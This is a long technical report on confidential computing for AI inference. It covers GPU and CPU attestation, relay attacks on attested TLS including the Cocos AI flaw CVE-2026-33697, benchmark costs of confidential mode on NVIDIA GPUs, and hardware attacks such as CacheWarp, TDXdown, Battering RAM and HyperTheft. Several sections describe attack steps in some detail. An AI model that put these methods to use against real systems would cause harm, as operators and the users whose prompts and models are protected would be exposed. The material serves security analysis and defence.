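The GPU's report contains measurements, version identifiers and the nonce, but none of these identifies the CVM that uses the GPU. A hostile operator could attach a fake GPU that forwards the CVM's request to a real GPU in another server. The real GPU would return a valid report with the right nonce.

A fake GPU could forward a real GPU's report, but it wouldn't have the session keys that the driver shares with the real GPU, so it shouldn't be able to decrypt the weights. This only works if the GPU that signed the report is also the one at the other end of the session, which the confidential VM's software has to verify.

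The developer can't observe the session from outside and has to rely on that software, so the launch measurement needs to cover the NVIDIA driver and the program that checks the GPU. If it does, the hash in the 64 bytes shows that approved software presented this particular GPU report. In a server with eight GPUs, the software has to check each one, because even one fake GPU would receive part of the model and the activations.

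Attestation also describes the system's state only at the time of the check. If the GPU resets, it loses its session keys, and the CVM should check the GPU again before sending more data.

### Diversion to another genuine machine

The doctor's computer, which sends prompts over a TLS connection, has a different problem from the key server's. It must check that the connection ends inside the attested CVM. Attested TLS allows this by adding the hardware's report to the connection.

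Many designs put the report in the handshake, the opening messages in which the two sides agree on keys. This lets the client know whether it is talking to a TEE before it sends any data, according to *Why your RA-TLS private key is the weakest link*, a post on Google Cloud's community site.

In ordinary TLS, a certificate from a recognised authority proves the server's name. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposal called TLS-a, that send the hardware's report instead of that certificate. The client then learns which software the server runs but not whose server it is. Sardar explained in a 2026 talk at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, that an attacker can divert the connection to a different data centre because the report doesn't measure the server's name.

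Diversion could be harmful even though the other machine also has to be a genuine TEE with the same software. That machine could be in a country where the hospital may not send patient data, or in a room where the attacker can tamper with the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that only the risk of physical tampering makes diversion a threat, which leaves out legal restrictions on where data may go. It proposes adding proof of which organisation owns the machine.

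A simpler fix is to require an ordinary certificate as well. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) recommends this combination for regular applications.

### Seven bindings, none of which stops relaying

In a relay attack, the attacker gets a genuine report from a CVM and presents it to the client as their own. The client then encrypts its data to the attacker, who runs no protected hardware.

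To prevent relaying, the attestation report has to contain something that ties it to the connection. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) tested seven choices for what that could be and found that all of them allowed relaying. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

The results depend on how TLS creates its keys. The client and server calculate a shared secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. They derive handshake keys from it to encrypt the rest of the handshake, and then application keys to encrypt the data. A report tied to the application keys would be useless on any other connection.

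| What the report is tied to | Where it is used | Tied to the shared secret? | Tied to handshake or application keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, original specification | No | No |
| A separate attestation nonce | No known product | No | No |
| The early exporter, a value that TLS can derive during the handshake | No known product | Yes | No |
| The server's public key | No known product | No | No |
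| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No known product | Yes | No |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI 0.8.2, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | An earlier proposed internet standard | Yes | No |

Sardar and colleagues also propose an eighth method that ties the report to the handshake keys. They doubt that any report sent during the handshake can be tied to the application keys without further assumptions. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) explains that the hardware produces the report before the application keys exist.

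### How the attack on Cocos AI works

Cocos AI is a platform that lets several parties run AI on their combined data inside a CVM. Its developers describe the attack in detail in Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina's *TLS and TEEs*:

1. The client sends a 64-byte nonce in its first message. An attacker who controls the host forwards it to the genuine CVM.
2. The CVM creates a key pair for this connection. It hashes the public key and the nonce into the processor's report, and puts the report in its certificate.
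3. The attacker, who has somehow obtained the CVM's private key, shows the client this certificate and signs the handshake with the stolen key.
4. The client finds a fresh nonce, the right public key and correct measurements. It accepts the connection and encrypts its data with keys that the attacker shares.

The difficult part for an attacker is stealing the private key, which the CVM is supposed to protect. Miladinovic and colleagues say their protocol is secure if the key never leaves the TEE, but agree security shouldn't depend on this alone. The key could leak through a bug in the server's code. It could also be predictable. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues mention a flaw that made AMD's Zen 5 processors sometimes return poor random numbers while signalling success. In other systems, someone outside the CVM creates the key and installs it later.

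Sardar (2026) shows in slides for a standards meeting that when the report is tied only to a nonce, an attacker can pass the check without stealing anything, by sending the nonce to a genuine machine and returning that machine's report. Meta's original specification for Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, tied the report only to a nonce. Meta's update also ties it to the server's public key, so an attacker should now need the private key too.

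The key release in the worked example is less exposed to relay attacks than a TLS connection. The developer encrypts the weights' key with the public key in the report, so an attacker who relays the messages gets only ciphertext. If the CVM's private key leaked, though, the attacker could decrypt that key and then the weights.

### CVE-2026-33697 and the replies

The flaw in Cocos AI received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. According to Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD's and Intel's technology. Cocos AI's developers plan first to tie the attestation report to the handshake keys, and later to explore running attestation after the handshake.

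Other projects followed over the summer. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its project in July, and the proponents of the earlier standard withdrew it the next day. In September, Privasys, a company with similar software, switched to attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems published an advisory about relaying in July and another, rated critical, in August. Sardar and colleagues reported in September that Contrast and Meta's system were still vulnerable.

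The evidence consists of formal proofs and working demonstrations by other researchers, not known thefts of user data. Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score with the lower or missing scores of hardware attacks, and conclude that attested TLS is one of confidential computing's weakest links. This comparison is unreliable because Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent, so attacks such as TEE.fail, which can steal a processor's attestation keys, have no score.

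Van Lare, who works for the confidential computing company Anjuna, replies that the flaw is in one kind of protocol, not in the hardware or in attestation generally, and the research supports that. He recommends an approach that Anjuna sells, which is to attest each machine first, give it a secret if it passes, and build the connection from that secret. The secret still has to reach the right machine, so a leaked private key could defeat this approach too.

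The standards dispute is mostly about leaked keys. Sheffer and colleagues tie the report to the opening handshake messages and the server's public key. They say this prevents relaying as long as the private key is created in the TEE and never leaves it. Sardar and colleagues reject the design because it doesn't include a shared secret. They want attestation to happen after the handshake, when the application keys exist.

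Their approach looks safer because it can tie the report to the keys that encrypt the data. But the client must wait for the check to finish before sending prompts, and the application may need changes. Sheffer and colleagues keep everything inside TLS, so applications need only new settings.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS, has a working group called SEAT for this problem. According to the IETF's *SEAT* minutes from November 2025, area director Paul Wouters told participants to pick the best solution and said, "Nothing is excluded at this point." The group's draft charter calls for fresh evidence on each connection and for formal analysis alongside the specification. Both competing designs are still individual proposals.

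Another design, TLSLatch, from *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026), needs no changes to existing TLS software. It puts a hash of the server's Diffie-Hellman value in the attestation report, and the client compares this with a hash of the value it received. If an attacker replaces the value, the hashes won't match. An attacker who forwards the original value can't calculate the shared secret without stealing the secret number behind it, which the server normally uses for only one connection.

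### Whom the verifier still has to trust

Above all, the verifier has to trust the chip makers' root keys, because anyone who could sign with them could certify a fake processor or GPU. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that Intel and AMD probably keep key material for every processor, which a government could demand. The essay calls this speculative.

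Verification also depends on the chip makers' online services. AMD and Intel supply certificates for their processors, and NVIDIA supplies reference values and revocation status. The operator often controls the CVM's network connection and can block a revocation request. A verifier that treats a missing response as approval would then accept a GPU with a stolen key, so it should release nothing until it gets a signed, recent response. Revocation helps only after someone has noticed the theft.

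Someone must also decide which software measurements are acceptable. Outsiders can check what a measured program does if they can read its source code and rebuild it to get the same hash. The Ritual engineer reports that Google publishes the start-up firmware for its CVMs as signed binaries but does not publish their source code. On Azure, Intel's launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's operating system, and that layer reports on the operating system separately. Customers of both providers must therefore trust software from the provider they are trying to keep out.

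Some customers let a cloud provider's verification service check the reports for them. This saves work, but they rely on the provider's signed result instead of the processor's signature.

A valid report also doesn't show where the machine is. The engineer notes that Google's published firmware could run on a suitable Intel server in a basement, and the report would look the same as one from Google's data centre. Intel has designed an endorsement in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine, but the tools for it had not been released when the essay appeared. Azure already adds a certificate showing that a CVM runs in its cloud, though this still requires trusting Microsoft.

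### Could the makers replace a fused key?

All of these reports depend on public-key cryptography, either RSA or ECDSA, which uses elliptic curves. Anyone who broke ECDSA on the relevant curves could forge reports for machines with no protection, and the verifier would release its keys to those machines. An attacker who had recorded the encrypted traffic between a CVM and its GPU might also decrypt it years later by breaking the key exchange.

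The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It names no algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect attestation.

If a signature scheme failed, the makers couldn't change the fuses in chips they had already sold. But on AMD's and Intel's processors, replacement firmware could probably use the same fused secret to derive a key for a different scheme. AMD's signing key already changes with the firmware version, and Intel can update the Quoting Enclave.

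NVIDIA's position is less clear, because the GPU's permanent identity key signs the certificate for each new attestation key. If attackers could forge that signature, changing the attestation key alone wouldn't help. NVIDIA would need another way to recognise each GPU, and it is unknown whether existing chips allow one. For all three makers, permanent code in the chip also checks the signature on the first firmware that loads. If that code accepts only a signature scheme that has been broken, a firmware update can't fix it, and customers would need new hardware.

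## How much speed does confidential mode cost?

Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's arithmetic, but it does slow communication between the CPU and the GPU and between GPUs, so the slowdown depends on how much a program communicates. A language model may lose less than 1% of its speed on a well-configured server and more than a third on a badly configured one.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that large matrix multiplications on a B300 ran at 99.8% of ordinary speed in confidential mode. A chain of 96,000 multiplications that never involved the CPU took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. But copying data from main memory to the GPU slowed from 55 gigabytes per second to 11, because the data has to pass through the staging buffer in encrypted form.

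### A paired test on the B200

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of whole AI workloads. Asad and Grunseid ran each workload twice on the same server, with the same GPUs and disks, once with confidential mode and Intel TDX on and once with both off. They rebooted between runs because earlier programs can leave a GPU in a state that distorts the next measurement. One early run without a reboot showed a 16% performance loss when the real figure was 2%.

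| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, well configured | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| One GPU, stock settings | 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing services and benefits from reports of small speed losses. They published bad results as well as good ones, but the good ones depend on favourable conditions. The figures for four and eight GPUs are for MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, answering 32 requests at a time with long answers of 2,048 tokens. The single-GPU figure of under 1% comes from a test with fixed prompt and answer lengths. When they tried ten other combinations of lengths, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

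### The cost of each command

To run a model, the processor sends the GPU a long series of commands, each of which launches a GPU kernel. Confidential mode sends these commands over an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time per launch from 3.45 microseconds to 15.7. On a server with all eight GPUs in confidential mode, they measured about 31 microseconds per launch.

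Confidential mode adds the same amount of time to each kernel, whether the kernel does a lot of work or a little. This is bad for language models, which launch many short kernels for every token they generate.

CUDA graphs reduce the number of commands by letting a program record a sequence of launches once and then have the GPU replay it with a single command. Many serving programs already use CUDA graphs because they save time on ordinary GPUs too.

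To measure the effect, Asad and Grunseid built a simplified 36-layer language model. It needed 181 launches for each decode step, which generates one token for each of the eight requests the model is handling.

| | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 microseconds | 6,358 microseconds | 3,714 microseconds (140%) |
| One CUDA graph | 2,500 microseconds | 2,589 microseconds | 89 microseconds (4%) |

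Bundling the launches removed nearly all of the slowdown. Without bundling, confidential mode added 3,714 microseconds, but 181 launches at the measured 12.25 microseconds each account for only 2,217 microseconds, or about 60% of that increase. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole increase to launches and don't discuss the remaining time, about 1,500 microseconds.

The gap remains even on the pessimistic assumption that the GPU does nothing during a launch. The computation would then take 2,500 microseconds and the launches 2,842, and the total of 5,342 is still about 1,000 microseconds too short. Copying the result back to the processor probably doesn't explain the gap, since it took only about 5 microseconds in a similar test. Each launch may take longer in a long series than it does alone, but nobody has shown this.

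Real serving programs often can't put a whole step into one graph. vLLM, a popular one, splits its graphs at every attention layer, which left about 185 launches per step in a test with a 9-billion-parameter model. Confidential mode lengthened each step from 4.51 milliseconds to 6.79, so the model wrote a third fewer tokens per second. The added time per launch predicts this increase almost exactly, but the same calculation missed 40% of the increase in the simpler test, which makes the match less convincing.

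### When the processor and GPU stop overlapping

The loss of 35% to 39% with stock settings has another cause. Normally, the serving program SGLang has the processor collect the previous token and prepare the next step while the GPU works on the current token. In confidential mode, the command that copies a token back to the processor doesn't finish until the encrypted transfer is complete, so the processor has to wait for the copy and the GPU then has to wait for the processor.

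In confidential mode, with 64 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and output fell from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805. Copying data in a separate thread, so that the main program could continue, cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as in ordinary mode.

So most of this loss is a software problem. But the figures of 35% to 39% and under 1% aren't a direct before-and-after comparison, because the second comes from a model with 72 billion parameters. A larger model spends longer computing each token, so any fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time.

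Yin and Wang work for Phala, another company that sells confidential computing. They found a similar problem with vLLM on a B300:

| vLLM setting | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

Overlap makes vLLM faster in ordinary mode but slower in confidential mode, so a customer who keeps the default setting in confidential mode gets the worst result in the table.

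Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to small copies to the GPU rather than to launches. In their profile, 1,138 of these copies took an average of 1.39 milliseconds each instead of 0.03, which accounts for almost all of the slowdown. However, combining some of the copies or reusing their memory barely helped, and only changing the schedule made a large difference. Lost overlap is therefore the best-supported explanation in both studies, though they differ on which operations cause the delay.

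### The cost of each byte between GPUs

When a model is split across several GPUs, encrypted NVLink adds a slowdown that better scheduling can't remove. In tests on four B200s, Asad and Grunseid found that direct copies between GPUs lost 11% to 18% of their bandwidth. All-reduce bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second. They report this as a 10% loss, but their figures give 16%. Very small writes to another GPU took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. This delay particularly affects mixture-of-experts models because they send many small messages.

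Larger batches (more requests processed together) spread the delay of each launch over more tokens, but they don't reduce the time added per encrypted byte. The answer's length matters more. The model processes all the tokens of a prompt together, so the GPUs exchange a lot of data at once. While the model generates the answer, the GPUs exchange much less data at each step, and most of the delay overlaps with the time each GPU spends reading its own memory. A long answer therefore makes the first phase, where encryption adds the most delay, a smaller part of the total time.

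| Answer length, after a prompt of 1,024 tokens | Loss on eight GPUs |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

These are single runs, which can be off by about two percentage points. Repeated runs put the last figure at about 3%.

The hospital from the earlier examples would often turn long patient files into short summaries. The closest test had a prompt of about 32,000 tokens and an answer of 256. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% of its speed on four GPUs when pairs of GPUs shared the attention layers. Qwen3.5-397B lost only 1.9% when each of eight GPUs did the attention work for its own requests. These are different models, so the comparison isn't exact. But as prompts got longer, the loss grew for the model with shared attention and shrank for the other, which supports the explanation.

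Using fewer GPUs also reduces the loss. MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens per second as on eight, with half the confidential-mode loss. A customer with eight GPUs could probably serve more people by running two copies of this model, each on four GPUs.

Training requires large exchanges at every step. The 10% to 13% range excludes a run that used 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic and took 24% longer in confidential mode. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average. GPT-2-XL still took three times as long after small exchanges were combined into larger ones. The design tested encrypts and authenticates data at every step of an exchange, so these figures are a poor guide to Blackwell's hardware encryption.

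### Why other studies report different losses

Other measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to 63%. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on H100s rented from Azure, and confidential mode slowed it by 4% to 8%. Intel TDX slowed the model by a similar 5% to 11% when they ran it on a CPU alone.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, July 2026) reported larger losses on Google Cloud. Throughput, the total number of tokens per second, fell by 15.0% for Mistral-7B and 17.5% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The paper lists these losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the confidential speed, while the other studies divide by the ordinary speed. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

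| Study | GPU | Models | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4% to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35% to 63% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Several, up to 120 billion parameters | 1% to 28% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen 3.5 397B | 1% to 7.5% |

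Batch size explains some of the differences. Schambach and colleagues measured the largest slowdowns with small batches, short prompts and short answers, and the slowdown shrank as they increased the batch size from 1 to 64. Chrapek's team saw the same trend.

Larger models usually lose less speed because they do more work per launch. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than the smaller Mistral-7B, but Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token. Yin and Wang likewise found losses of 25% to 28% for mixture-of-experts models and 13% to 14% for models that use all their parameters.

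Software versions also affect the result, as the tests with overlap show. Wang's team didn't profile the GPU or the serving software, so we can't tell from their study how much of the loss better settings would recover. A faster GPU can also increase the percentage loss, because it shortens the computation but not the delays from confidential mode. In one test with the same model and serving software, Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on a B300.

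The loss can be hidden entirely on a lightly loaded server. With requests arriving at a fixed, modest rate, the B300 lost only 1.1% because it had spare capacity. A company that plans from such a test risks underestimating the capacity it needs. On Wang's H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B handled at most 0.84 requests per second in confidential mode and 1.01 in ordinary mode. With 32 simultaneous requests, the confidential server had reached its limit, and the median wait for a first token was 21 seconds, compared with 3 in ordinary mode. The researchers suggest starting with 15% to 25% extra capacity and then testing with real traffic.

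NVIDIA advertises that confidential mode delivers 98% of ordinary performance. In its table, performance fell by 2% or less in only 2 of the 14 tests, and the average loss was just under 4%. That is low for such a large model, though the ordinary server in the comparison may not have used its fastest settings (see the previous section on multiple GPUs).

### How PipeLLM hides the encryption

These low figures all apply only when the model stays in GPU memory. If it doesn't fit, the server keeps part of it in main memory and repeatedly sends pieces across PCIe. In *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024), confidential mode cut throughput by up to 88.2% for a model with 132 gigabytes of weights on an 80-gigabyte H100. A smaller model that fitted in GPU memory still lost 33% to 53% of its throughput under heavy load, because the server had to move parts of the key-value cache in and out of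 GPU memory.

Normally, the processor starts encrypting a piece of data only when the program requests the transfer, so the GPU has to wait. PipeLLM predicts which piece will come next and encrypts it while the GPU is still computing. This is possible because language models transfer data in a very regular pattern. For example, the server loads layers in the same order for every token.

The difficulty is the counter that prevents replay. Each message must use the next initialization vector (IV), so PipeLLM has to predict the message's position as well as its contents. Suppose the next IV is 501 and PipeLLM expects the GPU to need layer 7 soon:

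1. It encrypts layer 7 with IV 504, which leaves room for a few small messages first.
2. If only one small message comes first, the next IV is 502. PipeLLM sends two dummy messages of one byte each and then sends layer 7.
3. If four small messages come first, the next IV is 505. The encrypted copy is now useless, and PipeLLM has to encrypt layer 7 again.

PipeLLM also has to detect if the program changes the data after encryption. It makes the original memory read-only, so any attempt to change it triggers an alert. The encrypted copy stays in the CVM's private memory until PipeLLM has confirmed the prediction, so data from a wrong prediction never reaches the host.

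PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 19.6% in all the tests. When Tan and colleagues made it predict the order wrong every time, performance fell by only 8.3%, because it could still use much of the encrypted data later. The dummy messages create a new side channel that lets the host see when the server is swapping data and how often PipeLLM guesses wrong. The researchers don't know how useful this would be to an attacker.

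Swapping whole models is also slow in confidential mode. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) alternated among three models on one H100. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. For a customer with several rarely used models, swapping speed may matter more than the speed of any one model.

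### Start-up time

A CVM takes longer to start because the hardware has to prepare its encrypted memory and measure its contents. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) reports a boot time of about 8.3 seconds, compared with 3.7 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine.

Attestation adds about 1 to 24 seconds. Schambach and colleagues checked the processor and GPU in 1.16 seconds, but their verifier ran on the same machine and already had Intel's certificates. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), checking the platform took 8.3 seconds and checking the model took another 15.6. A server normally runs attestation once, at start-up, so it doesn't delay each request.

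Loading a model's weights can take minutes in confidential mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with vLLM's default loader. At the measured encrypted bandwidth of 11 gigabytes per second, the 59 gibibytes of weights (about 63 gigabytes) would take about 6 seconds, so bandwidth wasn't the main problem. A loader that sent large pieces over several secure channels at once took 8.4 seconds. Both loaders ran in confidential mode, so the difference between their times doesn't measure how much confidential mode slows loading.

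### Lost tools, electricity and rental prices

Developers also lose some of the tools they would use to find these delays. NVIDIA's profiler, Nsight Systems, can't trace GPU activity in confidential mode, and the usual GPU timers can return negative times. NVIDIA restricts them because precise timing could leak secrets. Unreliable timers can also slow the model down, because some serving software times several versions of a kernel to pick the fastest and may pick a slow one instead. NVIDIA's fix uses a different clock on the GPU.

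Confidential mode can increase the energy used per token, even when the GPU draws less power. In the Qwen3-8B test with stock settings, power fell from 687 watts to 543, but output fell by a much larger percentage, so each token took about 29% more energy. With good settings, the increase should be small. Asad and Grunseid conclude that confidential mode doesn't increase energy use because the GPU draws the same power or less, but it draws less partly because it spends more time waiting. Confidential mode also reserves 700 megabytes of the B200's 183 gigabytes of memory, which few customers would notice.

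None of these studies compares the hourly rent of the same GPU with and without confidential mode. If the rent is the same, a 3% loss of speed makes each token about 3% more expensive, and a 39% loss makes it 64% more expensive.

Chrapek and colleagues compared a confidential H100 with a CVM without a GPU. For a small model handling one short request at a time, the GPU cost up to twice as much per token because much of its computing capacity went unused. The costs evened out at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU. A CPU alone is therefore reasonable for a small, lightly used model, but not for a busy service.

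For some customers, the rule that a CVM with more than one GPU must have all eight matters more than any loss of speed. The rule seems to come from NVIDIA's confidential container software rather than the hardware, since Yin and Wang ran two CVMs on one B300 server at the same time, each with two GPUs and encrypted NVLink.

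## Can the operator of the machine still break the protection?

Yes, but how easily depends on whether the operator can open the server. An operator who controls only the host software needs a flaw in the processor, its firmware or the virtual machine's operating system, and updates usually fix such flaws once researchers report them. An operator who can also insert a small device between the processor and its memory can break the protection on fully updated Intel and AMD machines for less than $1,000, and neither company promises to prevent this.

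Nearly all of these attacks target the processor rather than the GPU. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) holds the prompts as text, the key to the encrypted weights and the session keys it shares with the GPU. Anyone who can read its memory therefore gets what confidential mode on the GPU was supposed to protect.

### Injected interrupts

A hypervisor must be able to interrupt a CVM, for example to signal that network data has arrived. Heckler, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2024, misuses this ability. On x86 processors, programs can request a service from the Linux kernel through one interrupt, which is an old method. The kernel performs the service and writes the result into a register, replacing the previous value.

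Suppose a login program has just put "password wrong" into that register. If the hypervisor injects the interrupt then, the kernel overwrites the value, and the program may read the new value as "password right". The researchers used this to get past the password checks of OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins, and sudo, which grants administrator rights. The AMD and Intel processors worked as designed, but Linux relied on the host to send the interrupt correctly.

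Linux now blocks this route. The fix is in the CVM's own kernel, so the customer has to install it, not the provider.

### Stepping through a program and counting instructions

If a hypervisor interrupts a CVM after every instruction, it can follow the program's path in detail. Intel's TDX Module has a defence against this. When interruptions come suspiciously fast, it runs a random number of the CVM's instructions before returning control to the hypervisor.

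TDXdown (2024), by researchers at the University of Lübeck, broke this defence in two ways. The module used elapsed time to estimate how much code had run, so slowing the processor's clock made a single instruction look like a long stretch of work. When the defence ran instructions, it also left traces in the cache that let the hypervisor count them. The researchers used such counts to recover a signing key.

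Intel fixed the clock trick in a new version of the module, but left the counting problem to programmers, who are supposed to write cryptographic code that runs the same number of instructions whatever the key is. These attacks work better against keys than against model weights, because matrix multiplication runs the same instructions whatever the weights are. A stolen key can still be enough to break the protection, since the relay attacks on attested TLS described earlier mostly needed a CVM's private key.

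*SKYFALL*, which AMD tracks as CVE-2026-40671, reads data more directly. AMD's processors keep recently used data unencrypted in a small cache and use a short hash of the address to predict where in the cache an item is. When two addresses have the same hash, the processor can briefly work with the wrong item before detecting the error, which leaves traces that an attacker can measure. *SKYFALL* shows that privileged host software can use these traces to extract the state of an SEV-SNP guest. AMD's earlier fixes for a similar attack had gaps. Memory encryption doesn't prevent the attack because it protects data only outside the chip.

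### Undone writes

SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a CVM's memory, but CacheWarp (2023) showed that the hypervisor could discard the CVM's own writes. A processor first stores new values in its cache and copies them to memory later. One privileged instruction clears the cache without copying anything back. If the hypervisor ran it at the right time, a variable in the CVM returned to its old value, and the program continued with the old value.

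The researchers used this technique to log in through OpenSSH without a password, become administrator and recover an RSA key. AMD released new microcode (the processor's internal, updatable instructions) for its third-generation EPYC chips. It did not release a fix for older chips because it had never promised that their versions of SEV would stop this kind of tampering.

### Before the page table of owners exists

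The Reverse Map Table records who owns each page of memory. Once it exists, it also keeps the hypervisor out of the pages that store the table itself. RMPocalypse (2025), also from ETH Zurich, exploited a gap in this protection while AMD's security processor was still creating the table. A single 8-byte write during this time could undermine the whole table, and the hypervisor could then turn on debugging in a CVM or forge its attestation. AMD released a firmware fix in October 2025.

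*Mior* (2026) describes another attack on the same set-up. The host changes how AMD's chip routes memory traffic, so the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of memory. The device returns the values the security processor expects, and the checks pass even though the real table was never set up. The hypervisor can then read and change CVM memory and forge valid attestation reports. The attack requires no physical access.

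| Attack | What the hypervisor does | Processors | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heckler | Injects an interrupt that changes a result | AMD, Intel | Linux update inside the CVM |
| TDXdown | Steps through or counts instructions | Intel | New TDX Module for stepping; careful programming for counting |
| CacheWarp | Discards the CVM's writes | AMD | Microcode for third-generation EPYC, none for older chips |
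| RMPocalypse | Corrupts the ownership table during set-up | AMD | Firmware, October 2025 |

### When the signing secret itself leaks

A customer can avoid most patched flaws by refusing attestation reports from old firmware. This works only if the operator can't forge the firmware version in the report. On AMD's processors, that requires the seed, the secret used to derive the signing key, to stay inside the chip.

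*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract that seed from third-generation (Milan) EPYC chips using software alone. The researchers first ran their own code on the security processor through a flaw in how it decrypts firmware. They then bypassed the access controls on the chip's fuses and read the seed. Anyone with the seed can calculate the signing key for any firmware version, including versions the machine isn't running.

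Updates can block the attack, but they can't change a seed that has already leaked. A verifier can't tell from the attestation report whether the seed has leaked, so the cautious choice is to stop accepting Milan machines for valuable secrets unless their owner is trustworthy anyway.

Customers also have to trust the processor's microcode. According to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD's check of microcode signatures used a weak hash, which let an attacker load malicious microcode on machines running SEV-SNP. AMD has since fixed the check.

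### Why equal data produces equal ciphertext

The physical attacks, and one software attack on neural networks, exploit how Intel and AMD encrypt main memory. Both use variants of AES called XTS or XEX, which encrypt each 16-byte block *P* roughly as follows:

*C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T*

*E* is AES encryption with the CVM's key, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and *T* is the tweak, a value calculated from the block's physical address. The tweak makes the same data encrypt differently at different addresses. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the key changes. The AES-GCM encryption on the PCIe link avoids this repetition with its advancing counter.

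An observer can exploit the repetition without knowing the key. If a block holds only "yes" or "no", it has two possible ciphertexts. Once the observer sees which one appears when the answer is known, they can read every later answer. The method gets harder as the number of possible values grows, but many programs store values from a small set.

### HyperTheft and model weights

HyperTheft (2024) used these repetitions to steal neural networks from AMD CVMs. As a network runs, it writes intermediate results that depend on its weights to memory, and the hypervisor records the ciphertexts. The attacker trains a second neural network on recordings from other models, then uses it to turn the victim's recording into weights. The resulting model behaves much like the victim's, though its weights aren't an exact copy.

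The attack works only if the model runs on the processor rather than a GPU, the hypervisor can read the CVM's ciphertext, and the attacker knows the network's structure, which is needed to train the second network. The targets were image-recognition networks, which are tiny compared with a current language model.

A language model on an H100 in confidential mode is much less exposed because its intermediate results stay in GPU memory, which the host can't read even as ciphertext. Companies that run small models on a CPU alone have more reason to worry. Ciphertext hiding on AMD's newer chips stops HyperTheft from reading the ciphertext through software, but someone who taps the memory bus can still see it.

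### The first attacks on memory modules

The BadRAM attack (2024) needed about $10 of equipment. Every memory module contains a chip that reports the module's size. The attacker altered this chip so that it reported twice the real size, which gave each real location two addresses. The hypervisor could then use the second address to tamper with protected memory. AMD added a startup check for duplicate addresses.

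Battering RAM, from 2025, got past that check with a $50 interposer, a circuit board that fits between the memory module and its socket. The interposer does nothing while the server starts, but later it "silently redirects protected addresses to attacker-controlled locations", its designers told The Hacker News (2025). On Intel's SGX, an older TEE that protects single programs, this let the designers copy a victim's ciphertext into their own program and read it there.

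According to Keysight (2025), researchers recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a genuine confidential virtual machine (CVM) on AMD's chips and replayed it while a malicious CVM was starting. The security processor then attested the malicious CVM as genuine.

WireTap, published at about the same time, passively recorded ciphertext on the memory bus and used the repetitions in it to recover an SGX attestation key.

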